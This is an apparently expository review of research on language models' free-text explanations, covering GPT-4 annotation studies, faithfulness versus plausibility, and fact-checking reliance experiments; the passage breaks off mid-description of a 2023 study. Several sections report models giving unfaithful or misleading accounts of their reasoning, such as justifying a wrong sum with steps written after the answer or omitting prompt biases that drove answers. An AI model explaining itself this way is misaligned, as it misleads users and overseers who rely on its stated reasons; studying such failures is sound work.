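# Which Properties of Natural Language Explanations Serve Which Readers of Language Models

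## Explanations in words, their properties and their readers

Large language models are programs trained on very large collections of text to continue a piece of writing. People use them to answer questions, write code and check claims, and the models often give reasons with their answers. A natural language explanation is a model's free-text statement of why it gave its answer. A model that produces an explanation together with its answer is called a self-rationalising model.

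Sun's doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), considers natural language explanations alongside two other forms. These are highlights, which mark the input words that mattered most to a prediction, and chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Researchers introduced chain of thought mainly to make answers more accurate, but readers can also inspect the steps.

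Explanations in prose have the advantage that anyone who can read the answer can read them. But they also share the habits of human explanation. People leave out what they expect the listener to know, pick one or two causes from many, give examples, and can argue fluently for something false. Whether these habits help depends on who is reading and why, since a pupil may need an example that an engineer looking for a fault would rather skip.

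### From annotated explanations to unrequested ones

Early self-rationalising models learned to write explanations from examples that people had written for one narrow task. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected such explanations for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the premise that an adult dressed in black holds a stick contradicts the hypothesis that an adult walks away empty-handed, and one annotator explained that holding a stick implies using one's hands. More than 6,000 paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote the explanations, first highlighting the words they thought essential and then composing a sentence around them.

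Some workers used templates that only repeated the two sentences, and the researchers collected replacements for the 11% of explanations that matched a template. They estimated the final error rate at 9.62% overall and 19.55% for entailment. One reason was that workers had an incentive to be brief and often gave only one of the arguments that the label required.

Camburu and colleagues then trained models on the collection in two arrangements. In the first, the model picked a label and then wrote an explanation for it. It labelled about 84% of the test pairs correctly, as many as a model that gave no explanations, but when the researchers read its explanations for 80 correctly labelled pairs, they scored only about 35% as correct. In the second, one network wrote an explanation from the two sentences, and a separate network chose a label from the explanation alone. Labelling accuracy fell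 to just under 82%, while the share of correct explanations rose to 64% in the best version. The models differed in more than the order of the steps, because the researchers had tuned the first for its labels alone, and the best version of the second had an attention mechanism, which lets a network weigh individual words of the input. Still, the first model's results show that a model can pick the right label and explain it badly.

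General-purpose models gain the ability to explain through a different kind of training. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, trace this ability to the many human explanations scattered through the training text and to the later stages of training, in which developers use example instructions and human feedback to shape the model's responses. These models can explain a far wider range of answers than the e-SNLI models could, and they often do so unasked. Nobody specified what these explanations should look like, so it is hard to predict how useful they will be. Kunz and Kuhlmann hypothesize that models adopt the habits of human explanation, especially those that help people communicate, and they tested this on the output of OpenAI's GPT-4.

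### What explanations leave out and what they add

Kunz and Kuhlmann focus on properties that other researchers had criticised as unfit for explaining a model's predictions. The broadest is incompleteness, which means that the explanation leaves out part of what leads to the answer. Sometimes the missing part is shared knowledge. For example, if someone says that Bert is wearing shorts because he is in Malta, the listener has to fill in that Malta is warm and that people like light clothes in warm places. Kunz and Kuhlmann caution that a model that imitates this style may not fully represent the concepts it leaves unstated.

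An explanation can also be incomplete through selectivity, which means that it includes only some of the contributing causes. For example, many people would accept methane from cattle as a sufficient explanation of why eating less beef helps against climate change, although land use and deforestation contribute too. Hardly anyone would mention the electricity that runs the cattle fences, and omitting it does no harm because its effect is negligible. Depending on what the reader means to do with the explanation, however, it might be harmful to leave out deforestation.

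An explanation is subjective when it rests on personal taste, opinion or bias. Travel advice is almost always subjective, and a friend who recommends Lisbon for its beautiful architecture and great food is open about it. Subjectivity is more troubling when a bias shapes the decision but is missing from the stated reasons, which also makes the explanation incomplete.

A misleading explanation argues for a wrong answer. Kunz and Kuhlmann give the example of someone who evaluates 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 as 11 "because 0.5+0.5=1 and 1+10=11". The right answer is 5.5. They attribute the mistake to ignorance of the rule that multiplication comes before addition, but that error alone would give 10. The explainer also replaced the multiplication with an addition, a second mistake that a reader looking for the first can miss.

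The last property on their list is the illustrative element, which is an example, analogy or picture in words added to aid understanding. It need not be part of how the explainer reached the answer. For example, an explainer could show why 12/4 equals 3 by describing a pizza cut into 12 pieces and shared equally among four people, who get three pieces each. Few adults work out the answer this way, but a child may find the pizza the most useful part of the reply.

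### Why people explain this way

Miller (2017), in the survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the psychologist Denis Hilton's view of explanation as a form of conversation. Hilton observed that the verb "to explain" has three places: someone explains something to someone. A person first works out why an event happened and then presents the explanation to a listener, following the rules that the philosopher Paul Grice described for cooperative talk. Under these rules, speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for, give as much information as the listener needs and no more, keep to the point, and be clear.

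A why-question also involves a comparison, usually an unspoken one. Hilton (1991) uses the example of why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan. If the questioner means "rather than on North Korea in 1951", a good answer is that in 1945 the United States did not have to fear nuclear retaliation from Japan's allies. That answer may be irrelevant to a questioner with another comparison in mind. *Explainable AI* (2017) reports the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that this makes explaining easier, because the explainer can answer the question completely by knowing what differs between the two cases, without knowing every cause.

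Experiments support the claim that people fit their explanations to the listener. Miller describes one in which Ben Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to a partner. Some partners supposedly knew about George already, some knew the circumstances of the fight, and some knew neither. Participants tended to name a single unusual factor that they thought their partner had not heard about, so their explanations changed with the partner's knowledge. Similarly, in Hilton's account of the Challenger disaster, a faulty seal is a better explanation of the space shuttle's explosion than the oxygen in the atmosphere, even though the oxygen is the more certain cause, because everyone takes the oxygen for granted.

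Saying more than necessary can also do harm. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from his weekly hours of study, either 3 or 31. When they added irrelevant details about him, the predictions became less extreme in both cases, apparently because people assumed that anything they were told must matter. In a follow-up, participants who learned that the details had been drawn at random did not show the effect. True but irrelevant facts in an explanation may therefore weaken the effect of the relevant ones.

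People also prefer simple explanations, so the one a reader finds most satisfying may not be the most probable. Tania Lombrozo described a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several separate ones. Without information on how common the diseases were, participants chose the single disease. With that information the preference weakened, but participants still chose the combination only when it was much more likely than the single disease.

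For some tasks, leaving out causes can make a system harder to understand. In a study that Miller also covers, Todd Kulesza and colleagues varied how correct a song recommender's explanations were and how many of the underlying causes they covered, then measured how well participants understood the system. Explanations that were both correct and complete produced the best understanding, though they demanded more effort. Participants liked correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for clarification more often when given them. The participants were trying to learn how a system behaves, which requires knowing more of the causes than following a single answer does.

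Explanations are also short because people often have little more to say. People believe they understand how things work in more detail than they do, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. In the procedure described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required real knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. Ratings fell after participants tried to explain the items, and the overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people make this error partly because they mistake knowing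 how to operate a device for knowing how its parts make it work.

Readers of explanations are open to the same illusion of understanding as writers. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that easy access to search engines and AI could strengthen it, since people may think a source has given a deep explanation when it has given a shallow one. The paper offers no experiment to support this conjecture about AI, but it fits Rozenblit and Keil's finding that people don't notice the gaps in their understanding until they have to spell out the steps.

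### Human explanations as a standard for models

If people explain only in fragments, their explanations are a questionable standard for grading a model. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, raised this objection with researchers who were collecting human explanations to train models and to score the explanations that models write. One of Tan's examples is the claim that the album No Way Out came out in 1997. A careful annotator might write that "it" in the source text refers to the album and that "on July 1, 1997" gives its release date. That explanation still omits what a year is, that 1997 is one, and all the rules of logic that connect these facts.

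More fundamentally, Tan doubts whether people can supply the reasons at all. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why. Psychologists have also found that people's reports on their own thinking are unreliable. In admissions decisions, for instance, people can use legitimate criteria to justify a preference based on race. Annotators also write explanations for incorrect labels, so a sensible-looking explanation is weak evidence that the label, or the reasoning, is sound. Tan concludes that researchers should be sceptical of human explanations as ground truth, but allows that incomplete ones can still be very useful if researchers work out what is missing.

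This is consistent with the psychology. An explanation for a listener can reasonably leave out the definition of a year, but a record of how someone reached a conclusion should include it. In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) start from counterfactual explanation, which explains an outcome by facts that would have changed it had they been different. They argue that a definition must also account for how far the listener already believes each fact offered. By that standard, the quality of an explanation depends on the listener as well as the wording. "He is in Malta" helps a friend who thought Bert was in Norway, but not his travelling companion, who already knows it. Mahon and colleagues add that good explanations of language models' outputs are especially hard to produce. A further difficulty is that a model writing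 for a stranger has, at best, an estimate of what the stranger believes.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

So far the explainer has been a person, and the test has been whether the listener understands. When a model explains its answer, we can also ask whether the explanation reflects how the model got that answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's answer, should be kept separate from plausibility, how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. In the paper's hypothetical example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may base a legal decision on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

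Checking whether explanations help people does not test whether they are faithful to the model's process. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that marks the supposedly important words of a text. It marks random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking markings and reject the silly ones, so their decisions improve even though the markings are random in every case. Asking people to rate faithfulness does not work either, since anyone who could see whether the explanation matched the model's process would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject treating faithfulness as a simple yes or no. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find a case where it departs from the model's process. They ask instead for measures of whether an explanation is faithful enough for a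 given use.

The gap persists in newer models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models explain their decisions by editing the input so that the decision would change. Larger models' edits were more faithful, meaning that they more often changed the model's own decision. Guiding the edits with rationales in the prompt brought them closer to human judgement but made them less faithful. A related measure, counterfactual simulatability, is how well an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to altered inputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations did help people make these predictions, despite the doubts about faithfulness.

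### What readers want and what they know

Most readers have a decision to make, often whether to accept the model's answer. Overreliance means accepting the answer when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so a reader who rejects every answer avoids overreliance but still fails to rely appropriately. Plausibility alone cannot ensure appropriate reliance, because a convincing explanation encourages readers to accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

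Kunz and Kuhlmann group the purposes of explanation under four goals: safety, trust, troubleshooting and knowledge discovery. Safety means that people can use the model under human oversight without risk of harm, and that someone remains in control and accountable. Trust is the user's confidence that the model works correctly, "be it justified or not". Troubleshooting means that developers find and, where they can, repair faults in the model. Knowledge discovery includes students learning what others already know and researchers looking for something new. Trust, defined this way, can conflict with safety, because an explanation that persuades a user to believe a wrong answer increases trust and makes the user less safe.

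Readers differ in how much they know about the subject and about AI, and someone may know a lot about one and little about the other. A lay user has no special knowledge of the subject, while a domain expert has training in it. Developers, who build or repair the model and want to know how it behaves, know the most about AI. Knowing the subject helps a reader notice a wrong answer, while knowing about AI gives a reader reason to doubt that the explanation describes how the model reached its answer. However, Jacovi and Goldberg cite evidence that even experts are too quick to trust that explanations are faithful. Miller argues that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge which explanations will be useful to lay users.

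A doctor who reads an X-ray with the help of an AI system is an expert in the subject but may be a lay reader when it comes to how AI systems work. She can check whether the shadow is in the location given in the explanation, but she may still assume the explanation records how the system reached its finding. The system's developer has more reason to doubt that but may be unable to read the X-ray.

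## GPT-4's explanations checked for human-like properties

If language models learn to explain from human writing, the habits of human explanation should appear in their output even when nobody has asked for an explanation. Kunz and Kuhlmann looked for these habits in Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses that researchers generated with a language model to train other models to follow instructions. They used a version with responses written by GPT-4. Developers train new models on this data, so GPT-4's ways of explaining may spread to those models.

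### The instructions and the raters

Kunz and Kuhlmann went through the shuffled data and kept instructions whose answers they judged could benefit from an explanation. They discarded 500 instructions in the course of finding 200 suitable ones. Those they discarded were creative tasks (such as writing two lines of iambic pentameter), very simple questions of fact (such as who wrote *Harry Potter*), and unclear instructions. The sample therefore shows how GPT-4 behaves when a request seems to call for reasons, but not how often it explains itself in general.

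Of the 200 instructions, 92 were requests for facts or for lists of facts or suggestions. Another 29 were requests to classify a sentence, 27 were requests for code, 26 were mathematical, and 19 concerned grammar and language. The other seven fit none of these groups.

Three raters based in Sweden, all experts on language models with a Master's degree, read each instruction with GPT-4's response and answered six yes/no questions. They first noted whether the response contained an explanation and whether they would have given one if a friend had asked. For each explanation, they then judged whether it listed contributing factors (the sign of selectivity), whether it included subjective or biased criteria, whether it included illustrative elements such as examples, and whether it was misleading.

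Kunz and Kuhlmann planned a seventh question, on whether the explanation relied on shared knowledge, but dropped it because the raters disagreed too much in a preliminary study. One disputed explanation concerned the statement that all atoms of the same element have the same mass. GPT-4 called the statement false because atoms of one element can have different numbers of neutrons. Two raters thought the explanation took for granted that neutrons have mass. The third thought any reader would know that or work it out from the text. As a result, the study covers only one of the two forms of incompleteness, the omission of causes.

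### How often GPT-4 explained itself

Averaged over the raters, 64.3% of GPT-4's responses contained an explanation, and the raters would have explained 62.5% of the answers themselves, with individual raters ranging from 50.0% to 74.5%. To see whether GPT-4 and the raters picked the same cases, Kunz and Kuhlmann computed Matthews correlation coefficients, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The coefficients for the three raters were 0.58, 0.48 and 0.70, so GPT-4 tended to explain where the raters would have, with plenty of exceptions.

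In the detailed results, a response counts as having an explanation or a property if at least two of the three raters said it did. By that rule, 137 of the 200 responses contained an explanation.

| Type of instruction | Instructions | GPT-4 explained | Raters would explain | Selective | Illustrative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts and lists | 92 | 80 | 78 | 64 | 63 |
| Text classification | 29 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
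| Code | 27 | 17 | 12 | 3 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 26 | 19 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Grammar and language | 19 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| All, including other | 200 | 137 | 125 | 79 | 86 |

Only one explanation counted as subjective, and none as misleading.

GPT-4 explained 87% of its answers to questions about facts and lists, and these were also its longest responses, averaging 168 tokens (words or parts of words). It explained only 11 of its 29 classifications, which averaged 24 tokens. In both groups, GPT-4 explained about as much as the raters would have, but in mathematics and code it explained noticeably more. For example, it tended to show the working for a sum, though the person asking may want only the number.

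### Two sets of totals

Kunz and Kuhlmann give different totals in their running text: 61 selective explanations, 58 illustrative, 8 subjective and 1 misleading. Both the preprint and the published version contain this conflict. Counting the same ratings more or less strictly can't explain it, because a stricter rule could lower the selective count from 79 to 61 and the illustrative count from 86 to 58, but could not also raise the subjective count from 1 to 8.

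The totals in the tables are probably more reliable than those in the text, because they are broken down by category and match a later remark in the text that the raters reported subjectivity in just one example within the named categories. However, the tables differ by one on the number of explanations for lists, code and classification. In both the tables and the text, selectivity and illustrative elements are common and the other two properties are rare. Illustrative elements are slightly more common than selectivity in the tables, but slightly less common in the text.

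### Why lists differ from mathematics and code

About four in five explanations of facts and lists were selective, compared with roughly one in five each for mathematics and code. Kunz and Kuhlmann attribute this difference to the subject matter. An explanation in mathematics or programming can often include every step from the question to the answer, so it doesn't need to be selective. Questions about nutrition or climate concern complex phenomena with many causes, and any readable answer has to choose among them.

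They also suggest that examples are frequent in mathematics and code because examples help people follow abstract reasoning. The counts support this for code, where 10 of the explanations had an illustrative element and only 3 were selective, but not for mathematics, where only 3 of 19 had an illustrative element. Grammar fits better, with 4 out of 6, though that is a tiny number. In one grammar case, a user asked which verb goes with the word "inevitable". GPT-4 answered "to be", listed some alternatives such as "seem" and "prove", and gave sample sentences. It didn't explain why those verbs are right, but someone could use the word without knowing that.

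The totals depend heavily on the mix of instructions. Facts and lists accounted for 64 of the 79 selective explanations and 63 of the 86 illustrative ones. Among explanations for other types of instruction, about a quarter were selective and about two fifths were illustrative. A sample with more programming and fewer lists would have made GPT-4 look much less selective.

The study's measure of selectivity also fails to separate harmless omissions from serious ones. Raters were asked whether an explanation listed contributing factors, and their written instructions noted only that the list "may not be complete". They could therefore answer yes without naming anything that was missing. In one example on which all three raters agreed, GPT-4 had to name three people who made significant contributions to robotics. It chose Masahiro Mori, Rodney Brooks and Cynthia Breazeal, and supported each choice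 with a few achievements, such as Breazeal's social robot Kismet. Kunz and Kuhlmann reason that all three must have done more than GPT-4 mentioned, which is surely true, but those omissions are harmless. An explanation of climate change that omits deforestation would also get a yes. A reader who has to act on an explanation mainly needs to know whether a missing cause would have changed the decision, which the raters did not assess.

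### The rare properties

GPT-4's only subjective explanation came in a list of the advantages of learning to code. Alongside job prospects and problem-solving skills, GPT-4 listed personal satisfaction, calling coding empowering and rewarding without acknowledging that some people find it neither. Kunz and Kuhlmann believe such cases are rare because developers of commercial models discourage bias during the later stages of training. If so, the training could have removed openly personal reasons from the explanations while leaving biases in the decisions. The raters saw only the text, so they could not have detected this.

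No explanation reached the two-rater threshold for being misleading, but at least one was misleading. GPT-4 was asked to create a regular expression, a pattern that programs use to search text, for all words with three consonants and one vowel. Its pattern matches only words with three consonants followed by a vowel. GPT-4 explained the pattern symbol by symbol, mostly accurately, but wrongly concluded that it would match "milk", "help" and "desk", where the vowel is the second letter.

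Only one of the three raters noticed the mistake. The other two agreed once it was pointed out, which may be why the running text has one misleading explanation and the table has none. The raters were experts on language models, and their task included looking for this kind of fault. Their written instructions did not ask them to run code or look up facts, so the count of misleading explanations includes only errors that two people happened to see. A false claim in a list of health tips would take longer to check than a regular expression, which programmers can test in seconds, and some false claims of that kind may also have gone unnoticed.

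### A wrong sum and its explanation

Kunz and Kuhlmann suspected that misleading explanations were scarce because a language model had written the instructions. It would tend to write questions that resemble its training text, and models usually get those right. To try something less familiar, they made up a sum with uncommon numbers, 1/7 + 1/17 + 0.54. The model answered 0.8117. When they asked it to explain, it replied that the fractions add up to 0.7117 and that adding this to 0.54 gives 0.8117.

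The fractions 1/7 and 1/17 are about 0.1429 and 0.0588, which sum to 0.2017. Adding 0.54 gives 0.7417. The explanation's method is sound, but it gets both results wrong. Its second step also doesn't follow from its first, because 0.7117 + 0.54 is 1.2517. The model had given its answer before writing any steps, so the written steps cannot have produced the number. It may have written steps that led to the figure it had already given.

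The explanation would probably make a trusting lay user more confident in the wrong answer. It describes the right procedure, adding the fractions and then the decimal, and gives figures to four decimal places. To someone who had forgotten how to add fractions, the method would seem vaguely familiar and the calculation would look careful.

A competent user can easily catch the error. Both fractions are below 0.2, so they can't add up to 0.7117, and in the second step, 0.7 plus 0.5 is more than 1. The explanation helps this user reject the answer, since 0.8117 alone is close enough to the truth to look reasonable. But it is a poor starting point for correcting the answer, because a user who notices and fixes only the bad addition gets 1.2517, which is further from the right answer than the model was.

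The exchange gives a developer evidence that the model can describe a method it fails to carry out, and that it will justify a wrong number if asked, but it does not locate the fault. A developer who took the explanation literally would look for one failure in adding fractions and another in adding decimals, which would waste time if the figure 0.7117 played no part in producing the answer. It would be better to treat the explanation as a hint, give the model many similar sums and see which kinds of error recur.

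Kunz and Kuhlmann present the example, a single exchange, as anecdotal. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models are much stronger at mathematics, so this error is not evidence of how current systems typically perform. The example still shows that a fluent explanation can accompany a wrong answer, which can happen with any question that is hard for a model.

### The argument from properties to goals

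Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that no property is good or bad in itself, because its effect depends on what the reader wants. They consider the goals of safety, trust, troubleshooting and knowledge discovery, and for knowledge discovery they treat students and researchers separately. The table sets out their argument.

| Goal | Selectivity and other omissions | Illustrative elements | Subjectivity | Misleading explanations |
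| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Make the model's reasons easier to check, but dangerous if they hide a bias | Make the reasons easier to check | Can reveal where model and user disagree | Can draw a lay or inattentive user into a harmful decision |
| Trust | Likely to raise it, because people expect them | Likely to raise it | Can lower it when obvious | Can lower it among users who don't know how the system works |
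| Troubleshooting | Limiting but often unavoidable | Less desirable | Limiting but often unavoidable | Can expose the model's fallacies |
| Learning (student) | Usually help by simplifying, sometimes mislead | Make the material more accessible | Can mislead | Harmful, since the student can't judge them |
| Discovery (researcher) | Not discussed | Not discussed | Not discussed | Can mislead, but may come with new connections |

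The safety argument assumes a critical reader who can compare the model's stated reasons with their own beliefs. A short explanation with an example makes this comparison easier than a complete explanation would, but it is dangerous if it omits the factor that should have worried the reader. Suppose a model recommends rejecting a loan and gives the applicant's income as the reason, when the applicant's neighbourhood also influenced the recommendation. A careful reader may find nothing wrong, because everything in the explanation is true.

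Kunz and Kuhlmann warn that confident explanations of wrong answers can reduce users' trust and can also mislead them, which is a safety concern. Which of these happens depends on whether the user notices the error. A lay user who catches the model justifying a wrong answer may stop believing it even when it is right, while one who misses the error will trust it more than it deserves.

Explanations are hard to use for troubleshooting mainly because nobody knows how they relate to the process that produced the answer. An example added to help the reader may be one more thing that played no part in that process. Kunz and Kuhlmann still see a use for incomplete and subjective explanations if they are somewhat consistent. If a model's explanations regularly lack the reasoning a task requires, the developer can investigate, and may trace the problem to a misleading pattern in the training data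 and change the data. Troubleshooting is the only goal for which they regard explaining wrong answers as a possible advantage with few reservations.

A student learning about nutrition benefits from a simplified account but cannot recognise a false one, so factual correctness matters most. A researcher is probably an expert and can decide whether to accept a new theory. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that a model that explains false answers may be more likely to make new connections, but they offer no evidence for this and do not consider the time an expert would spend discarding false leads.

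### Weighing the argument

The annotation study provides evidence that GPT-4's explanations had certain properties in this sample, but it did not test how those properties affect readers. Nobody in it used an explanation to make a decision, learn a subject or repair a model. The effects in the table are inferences from earlier research and common sense. Some are hard to doubt, such as the harm a false explanation can do to a student, but others could easily turn out differently with real readers. For instance, obvious subjectivity might increase trust in a travel tip, where people expect opinions, and reduce it in a medical answer.

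Kunz and Kuhlmann also acknowledge that three raters with similar training are a small and uniform sample. They report no measure of how well the raters agreed on the four properties. All the instructions were in English, so the explanations probably reflect the norms of the English-speaking world. Experts on language models may not be good judges of what a lay user needs. In one response, GPT-4 explained that a sentence was not a run-on because it had two independent clauses and a coordinating conjunction. All three raters noticed that this explanation assumed the reader knew the grammatical terms, but they might not notice every gap that would confuse a newcomer to the subject.

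Kunz and Kuhlmann did not test faithfulness either. They describe the explanations as "apparently not faithful" and as imitations of human explanations in the training text. Some support comes from experiments they cite, in which Miles Turpin and colleagues put superficial biases into prompts. The biases changed the models' answers, but the explanations never mentioned them. However, Sarah Wiegreffe and colleagues tested T5, a self-rationalising model from Google, and found that noise in the input affected its answers and explanations in related ways. They regard this as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

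Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, treat the faithfulness of such explanations as an open question. They argue that an explanation of doubtful faithfulness can still help people make informed decisions and take suitable action. If they are right, the parts of the table on safety and learning hold without assuming that explanations are unfaithful. A pupil who learns division from a pizza example benefits however the model reached its answer. The part on troubleshooting depends much more on that assumption, because a developer wants to know about the model itself.

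### Well-rated explanations and useful ones

There is also reason to doubt human ratings themselves. Before the GPT-4 study, *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirénius et al., 2022) compared people's ratings of explanations with how much the explanations helped another model choose the right label in a classification task. "Utility" here therefore means usefulness to a model.

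The researchers trained two versions of GPT-2, an early text-generating model from OpenAI. One learned only to write explanations, and the other was self-rationalising. Google's BERT model then read each question with a possible answer and an explanation, and predicted whether the answer was right. The questions came from ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge with explanations written by people. Each had five options, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers ran the same comparison on e-SNLI, the earlier collection of sentence pairs with explanations.

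Three of the researchers rated explanations for 200 random samples from each dataset. On ECQA, they clearly preferred the model that only wrote explanations. They judged that 28.5% of its explanations gave a valid line of reasoning, against 10.7% for the self-rationalising model, and rated them factually correct more often. Yet BERT was about as accurate after training on either model's explanations, answering 46.0% of the questions correctly with the preferred ones and 46.8% with the others, compared with 33.8% without any explanations.

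Kunz and colleagues suspect that the worse explanations helped because they contained more new material, even though most of it was false. One question is how an archaeologist feels when he sees artifacts he knows are fake. For the wrong option "painful memories", the preferred model wrote that painful memories is not a feeling, which is sensible but adds little to the question. The self-rationalising model wrote that a person "in fear of being embarrassed is called a bad person". Readers would not accept this as an explanation, but the words "fear" and "embarrassed" may have pointed BERT towards other options. The researchers did not test this idea.

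The explanations written by people show a similar gap. The raters found valid reasoning in only 49.0% of them, yet BERT reached 94.5% accuracy with them. Some merely stated that an option was not correct, which would give a classifier the label without explaining anything to a person.

Only ECQA shows the mismatch, since on e-SNLI the two models' explanations received similar ratings and were about equally useful. On ECQA, BERT scored only 25.3% and 23.1% when it was trained on human explanations and tested with generated ones. It benefited only after training on generated explanations, when it could learn which parts to rely on. The two models that generated the explanations were also small and weak by later standards.

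BERT may have used a stray word in a way a human reader would not, so the experiment does not predict which explanations help people. It does give a reason not to treat a good rating as evidence that an explanation is useful, whoever the user is. Kunz and colleagues recommend designing explanations for one use at a time, because those that convince human raters may not be suited to improving a model's performance. They also strongly advise against treating a generated explanation as evidence of how a model made its prediction.

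## Lay users checking facts with a model's explanation

Researchers have studied how models' explanations affect readers by showing the explanations to people who must decide something, often whether a claim is true. Fact-checking suits these experiments because each claim has a known answer, so researchers can count how often readers accept a model's verdict when it is right and when it is wrong. Most of the readers are crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online. They usually know little about the claims, so they have to judge the verdict mainly from what they see on the screen.

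### Explaining the verdict or the uncertainty

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations of a model's verdict with explanations of its uncertainty. The researchers hoped that readers who learned why the model was unsure would accept fewer wrong verdicts. They had 208 crowdworkers judge the same eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, had labelled each claim true or false using two evidence documents. The researchers chose the claims so that the model was right about half of them, and so that both right and wrong verdicts included some with high certainty and some with low certainty.

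Every participant saw the claim, the model's verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage. One group also read a verdict explanation, which used the evidence to justify the verdict. Another read an uncertainty explanation, which described the agreements and conflicts in the evidence that raised or lowered the model's certainty. The control group read only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage. Everyone could open the two evidence documents by clicking boxes in the same window.

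The researchers first planned to ask participants whether each claim was true or false. However, when they watched three people try the task, these people concentrated on the evidence and paid little attention to the model's output. The researchers instead asked participants to choose between using the model's prediction and doing more research, with a limit of five minutes per claim. The experiment therefore measured reliance, not how many claims people judged correctly.

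| Measure | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | Verdict and percentage only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used the prediction when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Rated usefulness of the explanation (1–7) | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.70 |
| Based decisions on the explanation | 59.5% | 61.4% | 34.4% |
| Based decisions on the evidence | 64.8% | 71.0% | 67.8% |
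| Opened every evidence document | 55% | 57% | 83% |

Participants used correct predictions about twice as often as wrong ones, so they were not accepting them blindly. But the type of explanation did not significantly affect how often they relied on a prediction, correct or not. People who read verdict explanations rated them more useful than the control group rated its bare sentence, but they were no better at deciding when to use the prediction.

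One of the claims shows why an uncertainty explanation can be hard to use. The claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The model classified this as false, with 31% certainty. According to the verdict explanation, the claim came from a misrepresented quotation, and a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less.

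The uncertainty explanation first cited a headline denying that a professor had said windmills would "never generate" the energy invested in them, as evidence against the claim. It then cited a fragment of the same headline, without the denial, as evidence for the claim. Its third point was that "expended to" matched "invested in building", which is irrelevant to whether windmills generate as much energy as building them takes. These details may describe what affected the model's certainty, but they give a reader little help in judging the claim. One participant in this group found some explanations "very contradictory and confused".

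All three groups also saw the certainty percentage, and they used 63% of the predictions with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. Readers may have learned most of what they wanted to know about the model's uncertainty from the certainty percentage, which would leave the explanation little to add.

### Evidence beside the explanation

Participants cited the evidence most often as a basis for their decisions (68% of decisions), followed by the explanation (52%), the verdict (41%) and the certainty figure (31%). Nearly two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Readers with a written explanation opened fewer documents than the control group, which suggests that the explanation sometimes took the place of the evidence. Some participants said they spotted errors in the model's logic by comparing its explanation with the documents.

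Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence helped prevent the explanations from causing overreliance. That is plausible, but they did not test it, because every group had the evidence. Participants could also avoid committing themselves by asking for more research, which is easier than declaring the model wrong. With only eight claims, some of the difference between right and wrong predictions may also come from the particular claims.

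Participants who trusted the model more tended to use its explanations more (r = 0.26) and the evidence less (r = −0.29). These correlations are weak and don't show whether distrust led people to use the evidence or the evidence led them to distrust the model. Across all participants, those with more trust also relied on the predictions more often (r = 0.43), but the correlation within each group is negative. These results can't both be right, because the groups barely differed in average trust or reliance. The group correlations average −0.29, the same as the correlation between trust and use of the evidence, so they may have been calculated for evidence instead of predictions.

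Readers also wanted to know where the evidence came from. The researchers had removed source names so that participants would not rely on the reputation of familiar sources, and had told them to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants still tried to guess a source's quality from its format and language, and most often from its use of statistics. Statistics are a poor sign of quality because false statements can include them too.

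### When the explanation argues for a wrong answer

An earlier experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), did measure accuracy. In it, 80 crowdworkers judged whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a collection whose writers had used Wikipedia to devise statements that would fool other people. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true. The model was GPT-3.5, then available through ChatGPT.

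The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had selected as relevant. A third group read GPT-3.5's explanation, which included its verdict. The fourth read two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The last group saw both the Wikipedia paragraphs and the explanation with the verdict.

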